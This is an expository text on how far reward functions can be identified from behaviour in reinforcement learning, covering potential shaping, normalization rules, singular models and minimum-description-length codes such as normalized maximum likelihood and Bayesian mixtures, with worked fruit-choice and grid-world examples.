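Redundancy is less obvious when actions have later consequences. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ below one that shrinks the reward of each later step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses how much of a reward function R(s, a, s′) one could recover from unlimited data of various kinds. It proves that a softmax policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change that leave the policy the same. This holds whether the agent expects to act optimally or by softmax in later steps.

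One of these changes is potential shaping, which replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that terminal states get zero. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, the potential added on entering each state cancels the one subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. The long-run value of every action in a state therefore changes by the same amount. Softmax depends only on differences between these values, so the policy stays the same.

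For example, an agent on a grid of squares can move in four directions or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for every step it begins on a goal square and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. If Φ is 10 on the goal square and 0 elsewhere, the new reward is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for staying on the goal, 9 for entering it, and −9 for leaving it. The agent behaves exactly as before.

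The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action. If a step on ice leads to either of two squares with equal probability, one can add 5 to the reward for the first and subtract 5 from the reward for the second. This change disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action. For such rewards, the shaping formula uses the average potential of the next state:

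R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The fruit example is the case γ = 0, with morning and evening as the two states. In each state, shaping then subtracts a constant from the rewards of both fruits.

Econometricians reached the result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that choice probabilities determine the reward up to essentially a potential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions over a finite number of steps. In their version, the reward for a state and action that never occur together can also be anything.

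### Twenty-five states and four actions

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), describe all the rewards that fit a given policy. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward has π as its softmax policy and v as its long-run value:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s),

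where λ is the noise scale. The behaviour fixes π but says nothing about v. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n·k numbers. The policy supplies n·(k − 1) independent values, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n dimensions remain free.

On a five-by-five grid with four moves and walls as before, the reward R(s, a) has 100 parameters. Shaping accounts for 25 dimensions, and the behaviour can determine the other 75. If the record has 1,000 steps, each parameter takes (1/2) log2 1000 = 4.98 bits and the whole reward takes 498 bits. About 125 of those bits encode a position along the shaping dimensions, which doesn't shorten the description of the behaviour.

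Whether this affects the choice of family depends on the alternative. If both families had 25 redundant dimensions, the 125 bits would cancel out of the comparison. Suppose instead that the alternative is a reward that depends only on the square, with 25 parameters. Cao and colleagues show that in an environment like this one, behaviour determines such a reward up to a single constant, so 24 of its 25 dimensions are identifiable. The larger family, in which the reward can also depend on the action, has 75 more parameters but only 51 more identifiable dimensions. To be selected, it must shorten the record by 374 bits if we count all parameters, or by 254 if we count only identifiable dimensions. If it shortens the record by 300 bits, it is selected only under the second count.

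The waste grows quickly as the reward takes more arguments. A table R(s, a, s′) that lists every possible next state has 2,500 entries, while the policy still has only 75 free values. Encoding the 2,425 redundant dimensions at 4.98 bits each would take about 12,000 bits.

### Fixing a normalization

The oldest remedy is to agree on a rule that picks one reward from each set of equivalent ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers the common rules with a single formula. In every state, a chosen weighted average of the actions' rewards must equal a chosen number:

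Σ_a μ(a|s) R(s, a) = g(s).

If μ puts all its weight on one reference action and g is zero, that action has zero reward in every state. Economists often use this rule, with an action such as doing nothing as the reference. If μ instead weights all actions equally and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero. Under either rule, each policy has exactly one reward that satisfies it, and the sender must transmit 75 numbers for the 25-state reward.

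A normalization can turn a simple reward into a complicated one. In the goal example, giving "stay" zero reward everywhere produces the version with 9 for entering and −9 for leaving. A normalization also doesn't determine the scale. With the pear's reward fixed at zero, the apple's reward is w, and three bits on the grid from −8 to 8 give a one-weight total of 38.39 bits. If the two rewards must sum to zero, the apple's reward is w/2. Its best-fitting value for the whole day is then 0.42, which the sender rounds to 1, and the total is 44.95 bits.

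For some purposes the choice of normalization rule makes no difference. The same 2025 paper proves that the difference in value between two policies is the same under every equivalent reward, provided the transition probabilities and the discount stay fixed. One can even use log π(a|s) as the reward, which only restates the observed choice probabilities. The normalization matters for interpreting the reward values themselves, or for predicting behaviour after the environment or the discount changes.

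Restricting the form of the reward also removes redundancy, but it may leave no reward that produces the behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that a policy has a reward depending only on the state if a system of n·k equations in n unknowns has a solution. For most policies it has none, so requiring a state-only reward excludes them, whereas a normalization excludes no policy.

### Counting only identifiable dimensions

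A sender who only wants to compare families can leave the reward unnormalized and set k to 75 instead of 100 in the (k/2) log2 n formula. This requires knowing the transition probabilities and the discount, because they determine which changes to the reward are shaping. The formula gives only a penalty, not an encoded message, so the receiver learns which family was selected but not which reward the sender chose.

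The distinction between identifiable and redundant dimensions is also less sharp in a finite record than in theory. Every action has positive probability under softmax, but with 1,000 steps and 100 combinations of square and move, some combinations may never occur. The record then contains little information about their rewards, though the parameter count still adds 4.98 bits for each.

### Sending the cheapest equivalent reward

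The sender can also keep all the redundant codewords and use the shortest one that produces the desired behaviour. A two-part code does this automatically, because it minimizes the total length and the behaviour's code length is the same under equivalent rewards. For models in general, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that computes it, and proves that minimizing the total length over hypotheses is the same as minimizing it over functions using this description length.

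This only helps if the codewords differ in length. On the grid of apple and pear rewards, all eight pairs for an indifferent agent take six bits, so the sender saves nothing by choosing among them. With unequal codewords the sender can save bits by choosing the shortest, but the choice between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well then depends on the coding language.

The goal example shows how arbitrary that decision can be. Suppose the code length increases with each nonzero entry in the table R(s, a). The reward of 1 per step on the goal has five nonzero entries, one for each action available there. If the goal is away from the walls, the version with 9 for entering and −9 for leaving has eight, so the per-step reward has the shorter code. If the goal is in a corner, only two squares adjoin it, so the second version has four nonzero entries and the shorter code. The preferred reward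 changes even though there is no new information about what the agent wants.

Two methods choose among equivalent rewards by simplicity, though neither uses a description length. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search over potentials to find the equivalent reward with the lowest cost. One of their costs favours rewards that are mostly close to zero, and the other favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. In a ten-by-ten grid world, they added shaping to a simple goal reward and then recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy, which they take as a sign that the learned rewards contained real errors as well as shaping. They recommend showing the user the results of several cost functions, since none captures everything that makes a reward easy to understand.

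Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the time-varying reward with the fewest changes that still produces the observed policy. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain it, and they prove that this finds the minimum number of changes. The criterion resembles a code that adds bits for each switch, such as the one between morning and evening in the fruit example. They note that there is generally no consensus on how to choose among the rewards that fit, and justify their own preference by the kinds of reward they expect in practice.

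### When the discount or the environment changes

The choice among equivalent rewards matters when someone uses the reward outside the setting that produced the record. No amount of data from agents with γ = 0.9 could distinguish the two goal rewards, but the rewards lead to different behavior when the discount is zero and the agent cares only about the current step. Next to the goal, an agent that gets 1 for each step it begins on the goal has no reason to prefer any action, so it enters with probability 20%. An agent that gets 9 for entering does so with probability 99.95%.

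Cao and colleagues relate the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a pattern that fits past decisions may fail under the new policy. The full version of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* includes a numerical example with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. Cao and colleagues fitted rewards from six random starting points, using the exact policy for a discount of 0.95 so that there was no sampling error. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true reward.

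They then added the policy that the same reward produces at a discount of 0.25, and recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. They prove that two policies suffice for this if the discounts or transition probabilities differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the condition to mean that identification fails if some potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, because the changed reward then fits both policies as well as the original does.

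In the 25-state case, a suitable second record makes 99 of the 100 dimensions identifiable. Reward bits that did not help encode the first record now shorten the description of the second. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore looks for environments that identify a transferable reward from the fewest demonstrations.

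Rewards that depend on the next state transfer even worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, S′-redistribution can give a reward any average value in the new environment while still fitting the old behaviour. Listing next states in the table therefore adds thousands of parameters, and the record does not constrain their values in the situations where they would matter.

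Observing behavior in more environments does not separate the reward from an unknown choice rule, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

### Singular models

Redundant parameters also undermine the derivation of the (k/2) log2 n formula, because the derivation requires positive Fisher information in every direction. A model is regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. The family with separate apple and pear rewards and the family with 100 reward numbers are both singular.

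Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend MDL to such models using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. They prove that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the true source's own code by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded term. Here λ no longer stands for the noise scale but for the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that equals 1 in regular models. A regular model with k parameters has λ = k/2, which gives the familiar formula. In a singular model λ is smaller.

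Sender and receiver agree on a finite set of distributions such that every member of the family is close to one of them, within a tolerance that shrinks as 1/n. For each distribution in the set, they measure the volume of parameter settings that produce nearly the same distribution. The code length is minus the logarithm of that volume's share of the total. A distribution that many settings produce therefore gets a short codeword, as when the two sides merged the duplicate pairs of fruit rewards.

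With separate apple and pear rewards, the settings close to the best fit form a strip. Its width is proportional to 1/√n because the difference between the rewards must be about right. Its length doesn't depend on n because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the fit. The area therefore shrinks as 1/√n and the code length grows as (1/2) log n, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two parameters. If both parameters mattered, the settings would form a small ellipse with an area proportional to 1/n, and λ would be 1. For the 25-state reward, the same reasoning gives λ = 37.5 instead of 50, so counting every parameter wastes 125 bits with 1,000 steps.

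In these cases λ is half the number of identifiable dimensions. The theory adds more than this count when the amount of redundancy varies within the family. Suppose the fruit weight is a product, w = a·b. If the true w is not zero, the settings of a and b that produce it form a curve, and λ is 1/2. If the true w is zero, either factor can be zero while the other is free, so the good settings form two crossing lines. λ is still 1/2, but m is 2, which shortens the message by a further log log n. Neural networks, which many researchers use to represent rewards, contain more complicated redundancies of this kind.

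Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters to ever fewer values until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the number of values needed grew linearly with their estimate of λ. They caution that such estimates are sensitive to the settings of the estimation method. They did not test reward functions. Their theorem also assumes independent observations from a source within the family, but successive steps of one trajectory depend on each other.

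The volume code also does not settle which scale to use. Equal volumes of w do not correspond to equal volumes of P(apple), so the bounded term depends on how the user writes the reward, and with 40 choices that term can decide the result. Normalized maximum likelihood assigns code lengths to whole records, so relabelling the parameters does not change those lengths.

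## Replacing the parameter code with normalized maximum likelihood

A two-part code assigns codewords to weights, and the scale, range and precision of those codewords have already changed the selected family several times. Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) encodes the behaviour without using codewords for weights. The sender and receiver list every possible record of behaviour, calculate each record's probability under the weight that fits it best, and scale these probabilities so that they add up to one. The result is a single probability distribution, and so a single code, for the whole reward family.

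Write P̂(x) for the probability of record x under the weight that fits x best. The NML probability of x is

P̂(x) / C, with C = Σ_y P̂(y),

where the sum runs over all possible records y. The code length is

−log2 P̂(x) + log2 C.

The first term is the best-fit length, and the second, log2 C, is the parametric complexity.

### Two choices by hand

An agent that chooses between an apple and a pear twice can produce four records. With one weight for both choices, the calculation is short:

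| Record | Best-fitting P(apple) | Best-fit probability | NML probability | NML length, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple, apple | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| apple, pear | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| pear, apple | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| pear, pear | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 |

The best-fit probabilities add up to 2.5. They exceed one because each record has its own best weight. Dividing by 2.5 gives the fourth column, and the parametric complexity is log2 2.5 = 1.32 bits. (No finite w makes P(apple) exactly 1, so the best-fit probability of two apples is the limit as w grows.)

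If a family contains only the indifferent agent, the best-fit probabilities sum to 1 and the complexity is zero. At the other extreme, suppose one choice is made in the morning and the other in the evening, and the family has a separate weight for each. Every record then has a best-fit probability of 1, so the sum is 4 and the complexity is 2 bits. Each of the four records takes 2 bits, the same as writing it out literally, because a family that fits every record perfectly can't shorten any of them.

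### Equal regret

The regret of a code on a record is the number of bits it uses beyond the best-fit length. For NML the regret is

[−log2 P̂(x) + log2 C] − [−log2 P̂(x)] = log2 C,

which doesn't depend on x. In the example, two apples take 1.32 bits against a best-fit length of 0, and an apple followed by a pear takes 3.32 against 2.

Equal regret also makes NML the code with the smallest possible worst-case regret. Probabilities sum to one under both NML and any other distribution Q over the same records, so Q must give at least one record a lower probability than NML does. Coding that record takes more bits with Q than with NML, so Q's worst-case regret is greater than NML's, which is log2 C.

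Shtar'kov posed and solved this problem in 1987. *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Myung, Navarro and Pitt, 2006) describes a later version by Rissanen that has the same solution. In this version, a "worst enemy" picks the distribution that generates the data, and the aim is to minimize the average regret under that distribution.

Neither version assumes that some reward in the family produced the behaviour. Grünwald and Navarro (2009), in *NML, Bayes and true distributions*, contrast this with classical hypothesis tests, whose error rates have no clear meaning if both hypotheses are false. With reward functions, both could realistically be false, since nobody expects people to follow softmax exactly. One weakness they name is that NML measures error by code length, and the model that predicts best by this measure may not be best by another, such as the number of choices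 it predicts correctly.

### Rescaled and redundant weights

NML uses the weights only to define P̂, the highest probability that any member of the family gives to a record. Two families that contain the same distributions over records therefore have the same NML code, even if they parameterize those distributions differently.

Changing the noise scale from 1 to 2 doubles the best-fitting w but does not change P̂. Describing the agent by P(apple) instead of w does not change P̂ either, although it changed the selected family when the sender used an eight-cell grid. Using separate rewards for apples and pears gives the same code as using only their difference. In the 25-state example, the 100-parameter reward has the same parametric complexity as any normalized version with 75 parameters, and the redundant dimensions do not have to be identified.

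Limiting the range of w changes the code because it removes distributions from the family, but the effect on the fruit record is small. Restricting every weight to between −4 and 4 increases the advantage of the two-weight family from 1.0 bit, as calculated below, to 1.1 bits. By contrast, halving the range on the eight-cell grid reversed the result.

### The fruit record

There are about 1.1 trillion possible records of 40 choices, but with one weight only the number of apples matters. All records with k apples have the same best-fit probability, so the sum reduces to 41 terms:

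C = Σ_k (40 choose k) · (k/40)^k · ((40 − k)/40)^(40 − k), with 0^0 = 1.

The counts 0 and 40 each contribute 1, and the observed count of 28 contributes about 0.14. The total over all counts from 0 to 40 is 8.61. As a check, the same formula for 10 choices gives 4.66, which matches the value Myung and colleagues report.

With two weights, the morning and evening choices have nothing in common, so the sum is the product of two smaller sums. Myung and colleagues derive this factorization for independent groups of data. For 20 choices the sum is 6.29, so the two-weight family has a sum of 6.29² = 39.61. The totals below are arithmetic on the invented record, in bits:

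| Family | Best-fit length | Sum C | Parametric complexity | NML total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 40.00 | 1 | 0 | 40.00 |
| One weight | 35.25 | 8.61 | 3.11 | 38.36 |
| Two weights | 32.05 | 39.61 | 5.31 | 37.36 |

The second weight saves 3.20 bits on the choices and adds 2.20 bits of complexity, so NML selects two weights by 1.0 bit. The record is twice as probable under the two-weight code as under the one-weight code, which is weak evidence. Even if an agent picked apples 70% of the time both morning and evening, NML would select two weights for about 9% of its records.

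### Why a grid can still be shorter

The two-part code with d = 2 needed 36.47 bits for the two-weight family, 0.89 fewer than NML. NML minimizes regret on the worst record, so another code can still do better on a particular record. Here the grid's midpoints happen to lie near the observed shares of apples, so the two-part code has a regret of 4.42 bits, against 5.31 for NML. If the agent had picked 40 apples, the regret would have been 11.71 bits with the grid and still 5.31 with NML. A sender who knew in advance that the shares would lie near the midpoints would be right to use the grid, but that knowledge would be a prior.

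The d = 2 code is also longer than it needs to be. Grünwald and Roos show that a two-part code is a special case of NML without the final division. For one weight and 20 choices, the highest probability that any of the four grid values gives each possible record, summed over all records, is 3.39. The sum is below four because an agent with one grid value sometimes produces a record that fits another better. This happens about 21% of the time for an agent with P(apple) = 0.625 and about 10% of the time for one with 0.875. Since each cell number has a probability of 1/4, the two-part code uses 3.39/4 = 85% of the available probability for each weight, or 72% for two weights. Dividing by 0.72 would shorten every two-weight message by 0.48 bits, giving 35.99 bits for the fruit record, but the sender could no longer split the message into a reward and a description of the choices.

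### The number of distinguishable rewards

The sum of 3.39 counts the grid values that 20 choices can distinguish, with a deduction for confusions. For a continuous family, C has a similar meaning. Rissanen derived an approximation in 1996 that makes the connection explicit. In natural logarithms, for a family with k parameters and n observations,

ln C ≈ (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix for one observation, det denotes the determinant, and the integral covers all parameter values. The first term contains (k/2) ln n. The second is the constant that the short formula leaves out, and it depends on the form of the family and the range of its parameters.

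For a single softmax weight, the Fisher information per choice is p(1 − p), where p is P(apple). The integral of √(p(1 − p)) over all w from minus infinity to infinity is exactly π. The approximation is therefore

C ≈ π · √(n/2π) = √(πn/2).

With 40 choices this is 7.93, so about eight values of the weight are distinguishable even though w can be any real number. The integrand shrinks exponentially as w moves away from zero. About 55% of the integral lies between −2 and 2, and about a sixth lies beyond ±4. The evenly spaced grid from −8 to 8 had half its cells beyond ±4.

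The exact sum for 40 choices is 8.61, so the approximation is about 0.7 too low, and the error is almost the same for 20 choices. With the approximation, the totals for the fruit record are 38.24 bits for one weight and 37.03 for two, so the two-weight total is lower by 1.2 bits instead of 1.0.

The square root of the determinant, scaled to integrate to one, is the Jeffreys prior. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) shows that suitable NML, mixture and predictive codes agree up to terms that vanish as the data grow.

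### Where the approximation fails

The approximation can go badly wrong when a parameter has little effect on behaviour. *A Note on the Applied Use of MDL Approximations* (Navarro, 2004) gives an example from research on human forgetting. One model says that the probability of recalling a word after time t is a·exp(−bt). A second model, a·exp(−b·t^w) with w between 0 and 1, includes the first as the special case w = 1. The exact NML sum of the second model can't be smaller than that of the first, because adding distributions to a family never lowers the best fit to any record. But the Fisher-information integral was 8.08 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one, and the approximation gave the larger model the lower complexity for every sample size below 2,096. All 77 data sets that Navarro and colleagues had studied were smaller than that, so the approximation would have selected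 the larger model every time, since it also fits better.

Geometrically, the extra parameter makes the model only slightly thicker in a new direction. The derivation assumes that the parameters that fit the data well form a small ellipsoid inside the model. Here the model is so thin that the ellipsoid sticks out on both sides, which Navarro describes as "like a marble embedded in a sheet of paper".

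The same failure can occur with rewards. Suppose the evening weight can differ from the morning weight by at most 0.1 in either direction. The exact sum can't be below 1, but with 40 choices the approximate sum for this family is 0.64, which gives a complexity of −0.65 bits. The approximation gives this family a lower complexity than the one-weight family until there are about 6,200 choices. This error can affect reward families that have narrow limits on some weights, or features that hardly influence the agent's actions.

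Navarro recommends checking that the ellipsoid is smaller than the model before using the formula, which means checking that the approximate sum is above 1. This check detects the problem in the fruit example but not in the forgetting models. By the same formula, the larger forgetting model passes at sample sizes of 11 and up, but the approximation ranks the two models correctly only at much larger sample sizes. Navarro notes that passing the check does not guarantee that the approximation is reliable.

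The problem also occurs in larger models such as Bayesian networks, which describe the dependencies among many variables. According to *On Model Selection, Bayesian Networks, and the Fisher Information Integral*, the approximation favours complex networks unless the sample is extremely large.

### The planned number of choices

C sums over every record that could have occurred, so it depends on how many choices the observer planned to record. For one weight, the sum is 2.5 with two choices and 78/27, or about 2.89, with three. Grünwald and Roos show that the planned number of choices therefore affects the probability of the first two. The NML probability that both are apples is 0.4 if the observer planned to stop there and 0.397 if the observer planned a third choice. Someone who wants to encode choices as they arrive, without knowing when they will end, cannot use NML directly.

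The sum depends on the stopping rule as well as the number of choices. Myung and colleagues give the example of 7 heads in 10 coin tosses, where the sum differs depending on whether the experimenter planned 10 tosses or planned to continue until the seventh head. In the fruit example, 28 apples and 12 pears take a total of 38.36 bits if the observer planned to stop after 40 choices. If the observer instead planned to stop at the twelfth pear, any number of apples could come first. The contributions to the sum from records with m apples would then shrink only in proportion to 1/m, so the sum would be infinite and NML would give no code length for the same 28 apples and 12 pears.

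Chris Wallace and David Dowe objected to this dependence in 1999 because it violates the likelihood principle, which holds that the probabilities of the observed data contain all the evidence about the parameters. Myung and colleagues leave the matter open, but mention Grünwald's view that stopping rules may be relevant when the goal is to transmit data, since a sender and receiver must agree on which messages are possible.

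Ignoring the stopping rule can produce lengths that no code has. Suppose the agent gets a third choice only if its first two choices differ. There are six possible records. Using the NML probabilities for two planned choices when the record has two, and for three when it has three, gives

0.4 + 0.4 + 4 × 0.0513 = 1.005.

The total is above one, which violates the Kraft inequality. The correct sum over the six records is C = 1 + 1 + 4 × 4/27 = 2.59, and dividing each record's maximized likelihood by C gives a valid code.

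### Visited states in a sequential task

When actions affect which states the agent reaches later, different choices would have led it to face different decisions. The user can either keep the visited states fixed and sum over the actions, or sum over whole trajectories, including states that the agent never reached.

A two-step task shows the difference. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay or go. If it goes, it reaches state B, where it can turn left or right. The reward family can produce any choice probabilities in each state.

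| Trajectory | Best-fit probability | Complexity with visited states fixed, bits | Complexity over all trajectories, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 1 | 1.32 | 1.70 |
| stay, go | 1/4 | 1.32 | 1.70 |
| go, left | 1 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| go, right | 1 | 2.00 | 1.70 |

Over all trajectories, the sum is 3.25 and the complexity is log2 3.25 = 1.70 bits. If the states are held fixed, the sum depends on which states the agent visited. It is 2.5 if the agent visited A twice, because both choices used the same set of probabilities, and 2 × 2 = 4 if the agent visited A and B, because each choice used a different set.

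Fixing the states treats them as information that the receiver already has. Grünwald and Roos treat inputs this way when they select variables for a regression. This is reasonable in the fruit example, where the choice of fruit doesn't affect the time of day. It is harder to defend here, because a receiver who knows that the second state was B already knows that the first action was "go", and needs no bits for it. The rule for a third fruit choice also turns the fruit example into a small sequential task, and the invalid total of 1.005 came from fixing the decisions that the agent happened to face.

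Summing over trajectories gives the length of a message that someone could send, and its regret is the same for every trajectory. In a random environment, each trajectory's best-fit probability also includes the transition probabilities. These don't depend on the reward, so they affect the sum but not the choice of weights. The user has to know them even for states the agent never visited, as well as the starting state and the planned number of steps.

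Fixing the states makes some calculations much easier. In the five-by-five grid, R(s, a) leaves the action probabilities in each square free. If the agent visited each square 40 times in its 1,000 steps, the normalizing sum is a product of 25 identical factors, each for 40 choices among four moves. Myung and colleagues describe a recursion that computes such sums from the sums for two options. Each factor is 220.8, which gives 7.79 bits per square and 195 bits in all.

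The formula (k/2) log2 n with 75 identifiable dimensions gives 374 bits, almost twice the NML complexity of 195 bits. It uses n = 1,000 for every parameter, although only 40 choices bear on each square's policy. By this formula, the larger family had to shorten the record by 254 bits to match a reward that depends only on the square. Under NML with fixed states, a saving of 195 bits is always enough, because the smaller family's complexity can't be below zero. A square that the agent never visited contributes a factor of 1, so it adds nothing to the NML complexity, whereas the formula adds about 15 bits for its three dimensions.

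### Estimating the sum

With four moves and 1,000 steps, the sum over trajectories includes 4^1000 action sequences, and each requires its own best-fitting reward. Grouping helped in the fruit example because only the number of apples mattered. When the reward depends only on the square, changing the reward for one square alters the long-run value of actions in many others, so the sum doesn't split into a factor for each square even with the states fixed.

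Sampling can estimate C without computing the full sum. Roos, in *Monte Carlo Estimation of Minimax Regret*, draws random records x from a distribution q and averages P̂(x)/q(x). The average approaches C as the number of draws grows, provided q gives a positive probability to every record that contributes to the sum. If q were the NML distribution, every draw would give C, but calculating that distribution requires knowing C. Drawing uniformly from all records works in principle but can converge very slowly, because P̂ varies widely between records. Roos got better results by drawing from a Bayesian mixture, which is close to the NML distribution.

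Roos tested this on Markov models, which predict each symbol from the few before it. The estimated complexity was about 5,550 bits for an alphabet of four symbols, a sequence of 15,625 symbols and a memory of five symbols. Thirty estimates, each from a single random sequence, all fell between about 5,450 and 5,650 bits. That is accurate enough to choose the memory length, because models with different memory lengths differed by much more. The (k/2) log2 n formula would give about 21,400 bits for the same model.

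The result is encouraging for reward families because a Markov model resembles a policy with a separate set of action probabilities for each situation. But the best fit for a Markov model can be found by counting symbols, while a reward family generally needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for each sampled trajectory. An error of 100 bits would also make a comparison as close as the one for the fruit record unreliable.

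Roos points out an upper limit that holds for any model of discrete data, even a neural network with billions of parameters. No best-fit probability exceeds 1, so C can't exceed the number of possible records. With K actions and n steps, the complexity is at most n·log2 K bits, which is 40 for the fruit record and 2,000 for the grid. A network that could fit every action sequence perfectly would reach this limit and wouldn't compress any of them.

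### Infinite sums and luckiness functions

The same limit guarantees that C is finite whenever the action set and the number of steps are finite. It doesn't apply when the agent picks a number, such as a steering angle or an amount to spend, from an unlimited range. If the agent's number is modelled as a prediction plus normally distributed error, every possible number has a member of the family centred on it. Every number then has the same best-fit density, and the total over the unlimited range is infinite.

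One repair is to limit the parameter range, but as Grünwald and Roos object, it is unclear where to put the boundaries. They prefer to multiply each probability by a luckiness function v(w) before maximizing:

NML with luckiness = max_w [P(x | w)·v(w)] / Σ_y max_w [P(y | w)·v(w)].

The function v can take any non-negative values that keep the sum finite. Setting v = 1 everywhere gives ordinary NML. A user who makes v large for some weights gets shorter codes for records that those weights fit, and longer codes for others. v is called a luckiness function because the user is lucky if the favoured weights fit the data.

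A luckiness function v resembles a prior but does not have to sum or integrate to one. It is a function, not a density, so converting from w to P(apple) does not change its value at any given parameter setting. A constant v therefore stays constant on every scale, unlike a uniform prior.

For example, let v = 4p(1 − p), where p is P(apple), so that v is 1 for an indifferent agent and falls towards zero as preferences get stronger. With two choices, the largest value of P·v, where P is the probability of the sequence, is 27/64 for two apples, at p = 3/4, and 1/4 for an apple and a pear in either order, at p = 1/2. The sum of the maxima over all four sequences falls from 2.5 to 1.34. Two apples take 1.67 bits instead of 1.32, and an apple followed by a pear takes 2.43 instead of 3.32. The selected weight for two apples is ln 3 = 1.10 instead of infinity.

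On the fruit record, applying the same luckiness function to each weight gives 37.52 bits with one weight and 36.07 with two. Both are shorter than under ordinary NML because the agent's preferences are moderate. The advantage of two weights grows from 1.0 to 1.45 bits, so the luckiness function restores some of the user's influence over the result.

Grünwald and Roos see two differences between choosing the luckiness function v and choosing a prior. A Bayesian who gives a reward a high prior probability considers it likely, or at least expects to predict best by acting as though it were. A user can give a simple reward a high luckiness value in the hope that it will already predict reasonably well from little data, even if they are nearly certain that a more complex one will do better later. Grünwald and Roos also recommend defaults. If the ordinary sum is finite and the user has no particular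 preference, v should be constant, because this gives the best worst case. If the sum is infinite, the user can set aside the first few observations and use their probability under each weight as v. The best-fitting weight for the remaining data is then the same as for the whole record.

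## Averaging over reward parameters with a Bayesian mixture

NML uses the best-fitting weights for every record that could have occurred, so the sender and receiver must know in advance which records are possible. A Bayesian mixture code instead averages over the weights, which lets the sender encode each choice as soon as the agent makes it, without knowing how many will follow. The user has to supply a prior for the average, and the prior can change the selected family.

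### From the best weight to the average

Write h(w) for the prior density of the weight w. The mixture code gives a record x the probability

P_mix(x) = ∫ P(x | w)·h(w) dw,

and the code length is −log2 P_mix(x). With several weights the integral covers all of them, and with a finite grid of weights it becomes a sum. The probabilities P(x | w) add up to one over all records for every w, so their average does too, and there is no normalizing sum to calculate.

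For two choices and a uniform prior on p = P(apple), two apples have probability 1/3, the average of p² for p between 0 and 1. Two pears also have probability 1/3, and each of the two records with one of each fruit has probability 1/6. The code lengths are 1.58 bits for two of the same fruit and 2.58 bits for one of each, compared with 1.32 and 3.32 bits under NML.

Bayesian statisticians call P_mix the marginal likelihood. Comparing two families by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, the Bayes factor, is equivalent to subtracting their code lengths. An MDL user can treat the prior as a way of distributing codewords, without believing that some weight in the family produced the behaviour. Grünwald and Navarro therefore decline to classify Bayesian inference as a whole by whether it assumes a true distribution.

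Grünwald shows that the mixture code is never longer than a two-part code with the same prior, because the two-part code uses only the largest term in the sum over weights, while the mixture uses the whole sum. On the four-cell grid for P(apple), averaging over the four values shortens the message from 37.97 to 37.93 bits with one weight and from 36.47 to 35.90 bits with two. Most of the saving with two weights comes from the evening, when the agent picked 11 apples and 9 pears. The value 0.625 fits those choices best, but 0.375 also gives them a substantial probability, which only the mixture includes.

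### Coding one action at a time

The sender can split the probability of a record into a prediction for each choice given the earlier ones. Under the uniform prior, if the agent has picked a apples in m choices, the next choice is an apple with probability

(a + 1)/(m + 2).

This is Laplace's rule. The first choice is an apple with probability 1/2, and after one apple the second is an apple with probability 2/3. The record apple, apple, pear has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which takes 3.58 bits. Reordering the three fruits changes the factors but not their product.

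These predictions don't depend on when the observer plans to stop, so the observer who stops after 40 choices and the one who stops at the twelfth pear get the same code length for the same record. NML gave no code length under the second plan.

The mixture also avoids NML's difficulty with states the agent never visited. In the two-step task, the agent could stay in state A or go to state B, where it could turn left or right. With a uniform prior on the choice probabilities in each state, the trajectories "stay, stay" and "stay, go" have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6, and the two that pass through B have 1/4 each. These four probabilities add up to one. The receiver works out the current state from the actions already decoded, so the sender only has to encode the next action. In a random environment, the sender must also transmit where each action led, but this takes the same number of bits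 under every reward.

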